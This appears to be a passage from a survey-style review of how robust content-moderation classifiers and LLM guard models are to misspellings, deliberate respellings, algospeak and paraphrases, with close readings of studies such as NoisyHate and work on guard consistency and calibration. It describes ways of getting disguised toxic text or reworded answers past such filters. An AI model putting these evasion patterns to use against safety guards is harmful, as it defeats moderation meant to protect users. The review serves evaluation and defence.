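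Character similarity is based on edit distance, so it can't detect when a negation reverses a sentence's meaning. Deleting "not" from "The mayor did not resign on Friday" removes 4 of 34 characters, counting a space, and gives a similarity of 0.88 to a sentence with the opposite meaning. In a 400-character post, the same deletion would give 0.99. BLEURT should do better because its training included contradictory sentences, which is partly why Przybyła and colleagues chose it. But its scores are averaged over sentences, so one reversed sentence has little effect in a long text. If one sentence in a 20-sentence article is reversed and scores 0.2 while the others stay at 1, the article still scores 0.96.

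Automatic measures also agreed poorly with human judges in a 2024 competition built on BODEGA, as Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) report in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. In experiments that use a language model to filter out bad paraphrases, the filter may also disagree with readers.

### What readers notice

Several studies have asked people to judge altered text. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) describes two earlier studies that it builds on. In the first, Morris and colleagues (2020) mixed original film-review sentences with versions altered by TextFooler, a widely used search method that replaces words, and asked ten people per sentence whether a computer had altered it. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

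Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested nine word-replacing searches on three collections of texts. People thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. When told how many words had changed, they found 45.3% of the changed words. For five of the nine searches, people would probably give the wrong label to more than a quarter of the altered texts.

Both studies asked a yes-or-no question, whereas Tonni and colleagues used a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the sentence and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Their 3,015 sentences were film reviews, each in its original form and in four altered versions, one from each of four searches that had flipped a BERT classifier's judgement. No participant saw two versions of the same review.

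| Version | Kind of change | Mean suspicion (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.05 |
| Alzantot | words | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | words | 2.24 |
| Pruthi | characters | 2.55 |
| BAE | words | 2.68 |

The altered sentences averaged 2.42, only 0.37 above the originals. For Alzantot and TextFooler, the difference was not statistically significant. Participants gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered sentences, but also to 17% of the originals.

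These results make the altered texts look much less suspicious than the earlier studies did. Tonni and colleagues point out that if every score above 1 counts as suspicion, the figure for altered texts rises to 71%, closer to the 60.3% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. But this does not reconcile the studies, because 61% of the untouched originals then count as suspicious too, compared with 21.4% in the earlier study. How the question is asked evidently matters a great deal. Raters also disagreed with one another, and only 43 of the 315 sentences rated by three people received the same score from all three.

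Similarity scores are no substitute for these ratings. Tonni and colleagues tried eleven scores, whose correlations with suspicion ranged from −0.14 to 0.02, where 0 means no relation. The strongest, BLEURT, accounted for only about 2% of the variation in suspicion. A model trained on the ratings did better, with a correlation of 0.52.

An altered sentence can read naturally but no longer mean the same as the original. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, showed people the original and the TextFooler version side by side, with the changed words highlighted. Participants rated 17.1% of 603 film-review pairs and 9.8% of 1,800 customer-review pairs as "very close". They placed 33.8% of the film-review pairs and 24.9% of the customer-review pairs in the two most distant categories. Highlighting the changes may have made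 people stricter, but some replacements were plainly bad. In one customer review, "china", meaning the country, became "porcelain".

How much a reader's suspicion matters depends on what the writer wants. A false news story or a fake review has to convince its readers, so clumsy wording defeats its purpose. An insult can hurt even if the reader sees that someone has altered it. When a moderation system removes an innocent comment because of an odd word, nobody was trying to fool a reader.

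### How many flips survive stricter limits

The usual reply to the objection is that stricter limits on the permitted changes lower the success rate without bringing it to zero. A stricter limit only removes changes from the permitted set, so by definition the share of texts that some permitted change can flip cannot rise. Experiments are needed to show how far it falls.

If the 20 texts per task in BODEGA's hand check were typical, counting only changes that left the original label correct would lower the share of flipped decisions from 83% to about 62% in fact checking, from 62% to about 37% for rumours, and from 90% to about 86% for news. These estimates are rough, and the true falls are probably larger because the hand check covered the highest-scoring changes. In the single-word study, readers kept the original category in 87% of judgements on news and 93% on film reviews, so most flips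 there also left the original label correct.

Tonni and colleagues tested a limit on suspicion by taking 61 TextFooler texts with a predicted suspicion above 2.5 and running the search again, rejecting any version above that value. The search found an acceptable version for 42 of the 61, or 69% (the paper prints 80.3%). They then showed 23 of the new versions next to the old ones, each pair to five people. In 18 cases, the majority thought the new version looked more like human writing.

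Their study of pairs tried another set of limits, which protected names, grammatical forms and English vocabulary. Of 449 customer reviews that people had rated as distant from the original, 247 received a better rating after a new search under these limits. Part of this gain is probably due to chance, because most reviews had only one rating, and a text picked for a bad rating tends to get a better one from the next person even if nobody changes it.

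The objection therefore rules out a substantial part of the reported success, though not most of it, and rules out more for rumours and factual claims than for long articles. Przybyła and colleagues recommend that platforms use such classifiers to decide what human moderators should look at first, and leave the final decision to people, partly because people can easily notice many of the alterations. The suspicion ratings suggest that this is often untrue of a single short text. But a moderator does not have to notice the tampering, because if the change preserved the meaning, they should give the altered text the same label as the original.

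## Misspellings and respellings that people write

Replacing a word often changes what a sentence means, which makes it hard to tell whether a flipped label is a mistake. Misspellings mostly avoid this problem. A reader who sees "doctro" in a sentence about a hospital knows the writer meant "doctor", so the correct label stays the same. If the decision flips, the cause is almost always how the model processes the text rather than a change in meaning.

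### How a typo changes the tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, not letters. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that keeps "young" as one token but splits the typo "youneg" into "you" and "neg". The first piece is a common word with a different meaning, so the model has to infer from context that the two pieces together mean "young".

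Models learn in training to treat many different tokens as the same word, because even a correctly spelled word has several versions. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), "apple" occurs 11 times in GPT-4's vocabulary, because adding a capital letter or a leading space produces a different token. The common versions appear very often in the training text, but a particular misspelling may hardly appear.

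*TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenizers that store complete words tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers that always use smaller pieces split the correct and misspelled words in more similar ways.

One wrong character is enough to misspell a word, so the share of words with errors is higher than the share of mistyped characters. If a writer mistypes 5% of characters at random, about 23% of five-letter words will contain an error (1 − 0.95^5). In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue 300 Wikipedia passages before and after altering them, and measured how much the continuation changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistyping 5% of the characters changed it by 0.51, while replacing 5% of the tokens with random ones changed it by only 0.18.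 Even replacing 30% of the tokens changed it by 0.58.

### Accidental errors and deliberate respellings

The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) separates typing errors from intentional misspellings and describes the intentional ones as a particular concern for moderation, because some writers use them to evade filters. But people also misspell words on purpose for innocent reasons, such as writing "sooo" for emphasis or "doin" to reflect how they speak.

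Typos and deliberate respellings tend to fall on different words. If a 25-word comment contains one insult, a typo in a random word will hit the insult 4% of the time. A writer who wants to get past a filter will respell the insult itself. Deliberate respelling is therefore closer to a targeted search, although a person usually makes only a few attempts, while a program can make hundreds.

Accidental errors can still make an automated system unreliable. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested models that sort user requests into categories. Software can act on such a model's decision automatically when the model's probability exceeds a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold so that, for example, 95% of these automatic decisions are correct. Brom found that a threshold chosen on clean text missed the target accuracy on text with ordinary typing errors.

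Brom also tested typos chosen to do harm, and found that a single typo could change a decision even when the model gave it a probability of 0.9999. At that probability, the leading option is at least 9.2 ahead of any other on the logit scale (the natural logarithm of 0.9999/0.0001). One wrong character can therefore change a model's scores by a large amount, so a wide margin is poor evidence that a decision is stable. Brom's models sort requests rather than moderate comments, but they turn scores into decisions in the same way.

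Misspellings can also lead a filter to block innocent text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model that wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests (69 of 4,234) and 13.9% of harmless requests that the experimenters had altered (500 of 3,599). Some of the alterations were much heavier than ordinary typing errors, so typing errors probably cause fewer false alarms than this. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that typing errors can also weaken detectors of malicious requests to chatbots.

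### Respellings from real comments

Many experiments create misspellings by rule, but Ye, Le and Lee (2023) used respellings that people had posted on social media for *NoisyHate*. They started with about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform that already had toxicity labels. Removing duplicates and any text with non-standard words left about 132,000 English texts.

Ye and colleagues then used a BERT classifier to find the word in each text that most affected the score, by leaving out one word at a time and recording the change. They replaced only that word, using a collection that groups words found on social media by sound and spelling, and they gave the rarer kinds of respelling a higher chance of selection. This produced 2,120 sentences.

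Five people compared each sentence with its original. They had to find and click on the respelled word, then rate how well it could replace the normal one. Ye and colleagues discarded the tasks in which people failed to find the word, which left 1,707 sentences, and kept the 1,339 (78%) whose respellings people rated highly. People rejected more than 30% of the respellings that dropped letters or used special characters, so even spellings taken from real posts are not always easy to read. Seeing the original must also have made the task easier than reading the respelled comment alone.

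NoisyHate therefore has natural spellings in targeted positions. The results show what happens when someone respells the most important word in a toxic comment, not how often people do this on a platform.

Ye and colleagues tested Perspective, BERT and a version of RoBERTa trained on tweets. Every text in the set is toxic, so a classifier's accuracy is the share of texts it detects. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.5. It shows ranges where only the order of the classifiers is known.

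| Classifier | Detected with normal spelling | Detected with one word respelled |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (tweets) | 91.5% | at most 55.7% |
| BERT | 81.4% to 91.5% | 55.7% |
| Perspective | 81.4% | 67.2% |

Perspective detected about 190 fewer of the 1,339 texts after the change. RoBERTa lost at least 36 percentage points, so an operator who chose it for its accuracy on clean text would have ended up with a much less stable classifier than Perspective. BERT's result may be slightly unfair, because a BERT model had picked the words to respell.

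The test can't measure false alarms, since it contains no harmless comments. A classifier that called every text toxic would detect 100% with either spelling. Lowering the threshold would also raise the detection rates, but the operator couldn't tell from this test how many harmless comments it would remove.

These results are out of date, because Perspective had already changed by 2022, when Ye and colleagues gave it four altered comments from studies published between 2017 and 2019. The comments had scored between 0.07 and 0.27 in those studies, but they scored between 0.55 and 0.88 in 2022. Two of them would still have fallen below the 0.8 threshold that Coral's commenting tool used by default.

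### Large language models as moderators

Larger models generally cope better with misspellings. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that GPT-4 was the most robust model and approached human resilience. This is encouraging for platforms that have replaced small classifiers with large models, but the comparisons covered tasks such as translation, where nobody has a reason to disguise the important words.

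*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) reports that nine language models all became significantly worse at detecting toxic Chinese text when it was disguised by changing how it was written. The average detection rate of o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, fell by more than 20%. Two DeepSeek models were only 59% accurate with instructions in Chinese and as little as 40% accurate with instructions in English. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the figures may overstate the weakness of current moderators.

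Algospeak is slang that people use to avoid automated moderation. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) studies it with seven language models and 700 examples about COVID-19, disguised to different degrees. As the disguise became heavier, the models detected less of the misinformation, but the disguised terms also became harder to understand. The experiment used language models in place of human readers. People who belong to a community that uses such slang may understand it far better, in which case this trade-off would protect a platform less than the results suggest.

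Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) found in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* that typographic changes reduced detection across thirteen widely deployed moderation systems, even though people could still read the text.

### Random damage and a targeted search

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calling the Bluff*, tested random and targeted changes on the best version of BRACE, their system for classifying harmful chat dialogues in Chinese, English and Spanish. They used 500 of their 9,000 test dialogues.

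The results are F1 scores, where F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Precision (P) is the share of flagged dialogues that are harmful, and recall (R) is the share of harmful dialogues that the model flags.

When Yu and colleagues deleted 30% of the characters at random, BRACE's F1 fell by 9.6%, from 0.858 to 0.776. About 60% of the dialogues in this collection are harmful, so a model that flagged every dialogue would have a precision of 0.60, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75. If the 500 dialogues contain the same proportion, the deletions removed about three-quarters of BRACE's advantage over a model that flags everything.

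TextFooler, which searches for word replacements that preserve the meaning, succeeded on only 6% of the texts. Random damage seems to have done more harm than this targeted search, the opposite of the result in *TEXTBUGGER*, but the amounts of damage are very different. With 30% of the characters gone, a five-letter word stays intact only 17% of the time (0.7^5), and in Chinese a single character can be a whole word. People might no longer agree on the label of such a text either, so some of the changed decisions may not be errors. TextFooler was also built for English, so it may have searched less effectively in the Chinese dialogues, which make up almost half of the full collection.

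The two figures are also not directly comparable, because F1, unlike an attack success rate, can hide flips that offset each other.

Milder changes had almost no effect on F1. Replacing characters with others that sound or look similar even raised it by 1.1 points, but Yu and colleagues give no estimates of uncertainty and warn against treating the increase as a real benefit. All these results come from one specialised model and 500 texts, so they are weak evidence about moderation systems in general.

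BRACE's judgements were stable under most changes of spelling, but they did not reliably reflect what the dialogues meant. In another test, Yu and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of dialogues, and the two dialogues in each pair ended with the same sentence. In one the speaker endorsed something harmful, and in the other the speaker only reported or opposed it. No version of the model judged both dialogues correctly in more than two pairs.

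### Changed answers behind a steady accuracy

Spelling errors can also change many decisions without much effect on accuracy. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes a program that makes standardised changes to text, because two studies of "typos" may have made quite different edits. Tran reports early results on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. The program altered only the questions, not the answer options.

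| Change to the question | Mean change in accuracy (points) | Net loss of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic typing errors | −2.30 | 27 |
| Repeated letters | −1.88 | 22 |
| Confusable words, such as "off" for "of" | −0.85 | 10 |
| Doubled spaces | −0.34 | 4 |

Confusable words barely changed any model's accuracy, but around fifty of each model's answers changed, about 4% of the questions. If all these changes were between right and wrong, a model with the average drop in accuracy would have lost about 30 correct answers and gained about 20.

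In one example, a model had to pick which of four things is not a form of precipitation. It correctly answered "wind", but chose "snow" after "of" became "off" in the question. Splitting words into unusual tokens can't fully explain such errors, because "off" is an ordinary word, and in one of Tran's examples the question had 20 tokens both before and after the change. Random sampling doesn't explain them either, because the test takes the option that the model ranks highest.

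Tran presents these results as a preview of a larger study. They are about question answering, not moderation, and a model choosing among four answers may be more or less stable than a classifier with two labels.

### Correcting the spelling before classification

A platform can try to correct misspellings before the text reaches the classifier, a step called normalisation. Ye and colleagues ran four spelling correctors on NoisyHate and measured how often each restored the original word. Google's search suggestions did best, at 75.5%, and NeuSpell, an open-source program, did worst, at 58.3%.

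Some of this success came from easy cases. Ye and colleagues ignored capitalization when comparing the corrected word with the original, so respellings that only changed capitals needed almost no correction. The four programs restored 87% to 96% of these, but only 29% to 81% of the other kinds.

Respelling lowered Perspective's detection rate by 14.2 points, to 67.2%. If the best corrector worked equally well on the texts that Perspective missed and on those it caught, it would recover about three-quarters of that loss and raise detection to about 78%. The real gain could be smaller, because the most unusual spellings are probably hard for both the corrector and the classifier.

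Every sentence in NoisyHate contains a respelled word, so the test also can't measure how often a corrector wrongly changes a word that needed no correction. Pyspellchecker, which had the second-best result, always gives its best guess for a word it does not recognise. This helps when the word is a disguised insult, but on ordinary posts it could alter surnames, dialect and new slang. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) describes a Korean dataset that would suit such a test better, since it pairs normal and disguised versions of both toxic and neutral texts.

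More cautious methods first decide which words to leave alone. *MultiLexNorm++* (2026), on normalising Asian languages, reports that language models have difficulty with the task without this step. Its method therefore uses a separate model to pick out the words that need correction. If a word nearly always had the same replacement in the training data, the method applies that replacement, and it uses a language model for the rest.

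Even an accurate correction can remove useful information. Some writers capitalise letters within a political party's name to spell an insult, and converting the name to lowercase removes the insult. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* keeps emoticons and punctuation patterns because heavy normalisation can erase signals that help distinguish kinds of hate speech. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) makes the wider point that some tasks, such as recognising a dialect, depend on spelling differences that other tasks should ignore.

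Training the classifier on misspelled text avoids rewriting anyone's words. In Brom's exploratory runs, this raised accuracy on text with typing errors without lowering it on clean text. A platform that prefers correction could run the classifier on both the original and the corrected version, and send the comment to a moderator when the two decisions differ, which could catch mistakes in either direction. For example, the word collection behind NoisyHate groups words by sound and treats "maim" and "mam" as versions of each other, so a corrector that relied on it could turn an affectionate message to someone's mother into a threat.

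## Rewording and the models that screen chatbot answers

A chatbot may decline a request by apologising or by changing the subject. A guard model that checks each reply before the user sees it should let both refusals through. Pinneri and Louizos, at Qualcomm, tested whether guards treat such versions alike. Rewording changes much more of a text than a typo does, but the spelling stays normal, so the guard receives only familiar tokens.

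In their paper's opening example, a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would show users the first refusal and block the second, although neither contains anything harmful.

Other results in the paper make it doubtful that the word "unsafe" is the cause. The appendix lists 19 refusals that people wrote and checked, some of them in the style of a pirate. Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard from Meta with 8 billion parameters, scored each one as the reply to a range of requests. A refusal to "engage in harmful discussions" averaged 0.999, and its score never differed from that of a standard refusal by more than 0.04. "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that." averaged 0.98, but its score differed from the standard refusal's by 0.96 for at least one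 request. For 14 of the 19, the largest difference was at least 0.79, enough to flip the label. The guard therefore accepts nearly all refusals on average but labels some of them unsafe after particular requests, even though it is instructed to judge only the answer.

Apologies can also sway language models that compare answers. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models to judge which source of answers was safer, and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

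### Making and checking the paraphrases

For the main test, Pinneri and Louizos took prompts from ToxiGen, a collection for research on detecting hate speech. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, wrote the answers and then rephrased each one, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone. The same model compared every paraphrase with its original and discarded any it classified as different in meaning.

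Qwen was tested as a judge of meaning on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. It accepted 301 pairs as equivalent, but people had rated 108 of these below 4, the level for very similar sentences with minor differences. Its precision was therefore 64%. Most of the mistakes were near misses, with only 18 rated below 3.

Pinneri and Louizos report a precision of over 90% on "high-similarity pairs" in their main text. In their appendix, the judge reaches 92% precision only when it accepts pairs with at least 98% confidence, and it then identifies just 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. They describe such a confidence limit as optional.

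The share of bad paraphrases in the experiment is probably well below 36%, because a model told to preserve meaning usually does, whereas only a quarter of the rated pairs were equivalent. But a model that misses a difference when rewriting a sentence may miss it again when checking. In one of the paper's examples, "Don't let anyone in." became "Prevent any unauthorized access.", and Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence allows authorized people in, so a few of the flips may be reasonable responses to a changed meaning.

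### Flip rates by confidence

Pinneri and Louizos count an answer as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets the other label. They report the label flip rate separately for answers first rated confidently safe (a score of 0.75 or more), confidently unsafe (0.25 or less) and ambiguous.

| Guard | Confidently safe | Ambiguous | Confidently unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
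| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |

High flip rates are expected in the ambiguous bin. It is harder to explain why a guard almost never reverses a confident "safe" but reverses a confident "unsafe" in a third to three-quarters of cases. Reversing an "unsafe" verdict would let the reworded answer through.

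Much of this contrast could arise because unsafe scores are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers score unsafe and the other 980 score safe, and that rewording flips 10 answers in each direction. The flip rate is then 50% for the unsafe answers and about 1% for the safe ones.

Pinneri and Louizos do not give the number of answers in each bin, but the percentages imply minimum sizes. The confidently safe bin must have held more than 1,500 answers to produce a rate of 0.06%. The unsafe bin may have been tiny. The smallest counts that fit the reported rates are 5 of 14 for the smaller Granite Guardian, 7 of 18 for the larger ShieldGemma and 17 of 32 for the smaller ShieldGemma. The other three rates are exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which could come from even fewer answers. The true counts may be multiples of these. But if 5 of 14 is right, the 95% confidence interval for the smaller Granite Guardian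 runs from about 16% to 61%, which is too wide to rank it against the other guards.

They do not give the number of paraphrases per answer either, although the flip rate depends on it. If each paraphrase had the same independent chance of flipping the label, a flip rate of 50% could mean a 13% chance per paraphrase with five paraphrases, or 3.4% with twenty. The figures in the table are therefore not the chance that a single rewording changes a guard's verdict.

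The measure may still rank models well. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses the same kind of flip rate for models that answer yes-or-no questions about medical images. On 500 questions, it compared this rate with the share of all paraphrase pairs that received contradictory answers. The two measures had a correlation of 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order.

Rewording has much less effect when it leaves the judged material unchanged. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent may take its next step. They reworded the user's request in six ways in English, from adding typing errors to using a polite, wordy style, but did not change the step. As a control, they altered only the spaces in the request. Compared with the control, rewording increased the rate of changed verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points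 for general-purpose guards and by 3.5 points for ShieldAgent, a guard built for judging agents.

These figures are averages over single rewordings, and they would be higher if a flip on any of the six rewordings counted. The control mattered most for gpt-oss-120b, which changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spaces differed.

### Training a guard towards one score

Pinneri and Louizos try to make the guards steadier without any human labels. The guard first scores all the paraphrases of an answer. A formula then turns these scores into a single target, and training adjusts a small set of added parameters so that every score in the set moves towards it. The quantity that training reduces is the average distance from the target,

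L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − t|

where pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i, n is the number of paraphrases and t is the target. The program calculates a new target from the guard's current scores at each step.

Using the mean score as the training target can bias a guard towards calling everything safe. Suppose five versions of one answer score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.96 and 0.99. Three are rated unsafe and two safe, but the two very high scores raise the mean to 0.51, so training towards it would teach the guard to call all five safe. In the experiments, training towards the mean consistently pushed scores upwards, and some guards no longer rated any answer as confidently unsafe. They flipped less often, but partly because of this bias, and their accuracy fell slightly.

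The alternative target depends on the skew of the scores, meaning whether they have a longer tail on one side. The program converts each score to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out the scores near 0 and 1. It then finds the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, the values a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up the sorted list, and calculates

skew = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

For the five scores above, the quartiles are −1.39, −0.85 and 3.18, and the skew is 0.76. A positive skew means that the tail points towards "safe", so the program uses the 25th percentile as its target. Here the target is 0.20, so the guard learns to call all five versions unsafe.

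If the scores have a tail towards "unsafe", the target is their 75th percentile. For scores of 0.01, 0.04, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the target is 0.80, so the guard learns to disregard the two very low scores. Pinneri and Louizos call the method conservative, but when the scores are skewed it follows the majority, whether that is "safe" or "unsafe". If the two low scores were correct, training would make the guard accept a harmful answer in every wording. The method leans towards caution only when the scores are roughly symmetrical, in which case the target is the 40th percentile.

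### Results after training

The table shows percentages before and after training towards the skew-aware target. The accuracy figures come from BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

| Guard | Average flip rate | Flips among answers scored below 0.5 | Flips among answers scored 0.5 or above | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
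| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

After training, the average flip rate fell for every guard, by 59% on average, and accuracy rose for five of the six. The first column is easy to misread because it is the plain mean of the three confidence bins, which for the larger Llama Guard is (50.00 + 83.33 + 0.25)/3 = 44.5%. A bin with perhaps a dozen answers therefore counts as much as one with more than 1,500. If 2% of the answers had scored below 0.5, this guard would have changed its judgement on about 1.7% of all answers before training, not 44.5%. The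 printed averages also contain errors. After training, the three bins average 27.8% for the larger Llama Guard, not the printed 24.7%, and 5.3% for the larger Granite Guardian, not the printed 9.1%.

The results look less favourable when the answers are divided only at the threshold, into safe and unsafe. Flips from unsafe to safe became rarer for all six guards, but flips from safe to unsafe became more common for five of them. Far more answers probably score as safe than as unsafe, so the total number of flips may have risen. If training did not change the proportion of safe and unsafe scores for the larger Llama Guard, its total fell only if more than about 10% of the answers scored as unsafe (below 0.5).

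An operator might still accept this trade-off, because letting a harmful answer through can be worse than blocking a harmless one. Training also changed some verdicts that were already stable. The larger Llama Guard scored two versions of a disparaging sentence about women and computer science at 0.94 and 0.90 before training, and at 0.44 and 0.40 afterwards. Both versions received the same verdict each time, but that verdict changed from safe to unsafe, which is probably better.

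Pinneri and Louizos report that the gains extend to styles the guards had not seen in training, but their results fully support this for only three of the six guards. They had the answers reworded as Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. The two ShieldGemma models and the smaller Granite Guardian became more stable on every group of answers. The other three guards flipped less often on confidently unsafe answers but more often on confidently safe ones. Their flip rates on the confidently safe answers rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard, from 13.3% to 17.0% for the smaller one, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian, which also became slightly less stable on ambiguous answers.

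Even before training, these styles flipped the verdict on between 6% and 49% of the answers confidently judged safe, compared with less than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. The guard may therefore block harmless replies when a user asks a chatbot to talk like a pirate.

After training, ShieldGemma's labels were more consistent but still inaccurate. The smaller version's average flip rate fell by four-fifths, but both versions still labelled only 49% of the BeaverTails answers correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would. Before training, the larger version had an accuracy of 47.7% and an F1 score of 0.617. Those figures imply that for every 100 answers it made about 42 correct decisions with one label, 6 with the other, and 52 errors, so it probably gave most answers the same label.

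Another possible fix is to adjust the threshold and leave the guard unchanged. Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, tested five moderation classifiers on 150 harmless requests and their paraphrases. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases. Punjabi's method sets a separate threshold for each request from the scores of its paraphrases, which brought the false alarm rate to between 11% and 23%. But it also lowered the detection of harmful requests from 36–100% to 10–42%, probably because the paraphrases of a harmful request are also harmful, so its score does not stand out from theirs.

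### Calibration and its link to flips

A guard is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, and the usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error. Researchers group the decisions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weight each gap by the group's share of the decisions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

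Here n_b is the number of decisions in group b and N is the total. Suppose a guard makes 80 decisions with 95% confidence and gets 64 right (80%), then makes 20 more with 60% confidence and gets 12 right (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues measured calibration error for nine guards on twelve collections of prompts and answers. Even the best guards averaged 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers, and researchers usually consider anything above 10% poor. Llama Guard 3 reached 32.3% on BeaverTails. Most guards were overconfident, and several made over half their predictions with more than 90% confidence. WildGuard classified prompts written to get past a chatbot's safety training well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its calibration error on them was 34.9%.

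Newer guards are better calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report a calibration error of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for their own guard. They think guards become overconfident because training rewards them only for the one-word verdict, so they can rely on a few telling phrases. In one of their examples, the verdict could depend on the position of the phrase "credit card details" in the sentence. Their guard hides parts of the text and tests whether the label "safe" or "unsafe" makes the hidden words easier to predict, so it has to consider the whole text. If they are right, reliance on phrases would also explain many flips after rewording, because a paraphrase can remove or add the phrase that determines the verdict.

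Pinneri and Louizos describe a two-way link between calibration and consistency. Their training reduced the calibration error of the smaller Llama Guard from 28.3% to 18.5% and that of the larger one from 25.6% to 18.3%. The largest improvement in the paper's tables is 35%, although the abstract gives a figure of up to 40%. The Granite Guardian models also became more consistent, but their calibration error rose, from 4.7% to 8.9% for the smaller model and from 8.7% to 12.7% for the larger one.

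A guard can have either consistency or calibration without the other, because calibration is measured over a whole collection of answers, and consistency depends on whether the judgement flips between two versions of one answer. A guard that gives every answer a safety score of 0.99 never flips, but it is badly calibrated if many of the answers are harmful. If 60% of the answers are safe, a guard that scores every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated and never flips, but it cannot tell safe answers from harmful ones.

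The evidence for the link in the other direction is even weaker. It comes from temperature scaling, a common method of correcting overconfidence, which takes a score p, divides ln(p/(1 − p)) by a constant T, and converts the result back into a score. (This T is unrelated to the temperature that controls a chatbot's randomness.) With T = 5, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.43 and a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69. Scores move closer to 0.5 but never cross it, so the decisions and flips stay the same.

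Temperature scaling nevertheless appeared to reduce ShieldGemma's flip rate for ambiguous answers from about 50% to 3%. At the temperature of 5 used for this guard, every original score between about 0.004 and 0.996 falls in the ambiguous bin. This added many answers that had been far from the threshold and seldom flipped, which lowered the bin's flip rate. Pinneri and Louizos explain in their appendix that no labels change, although the main text presents the lower rates as better consistency. Training also moves answers between bins, so part of the fall in the average flip rate may have the same cause.

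Calibration is more useful for deciding which verdicts a person should check. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that decides a case alone only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise passes it to a person or a stronger model. The researchers set the threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of the cases in their development data. Without special training for calibration, it decided only 34% to 42% of the cases in three new datasets, so an operator who had planned to review one case in five would have to review about three in five.

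Such a system also needs scores that vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports a calibration error of 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The guard that reasoned in writing gave nearly all its scores as 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false alarm rate of 1%.

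## Adding text while leaving the judged passage unchanged

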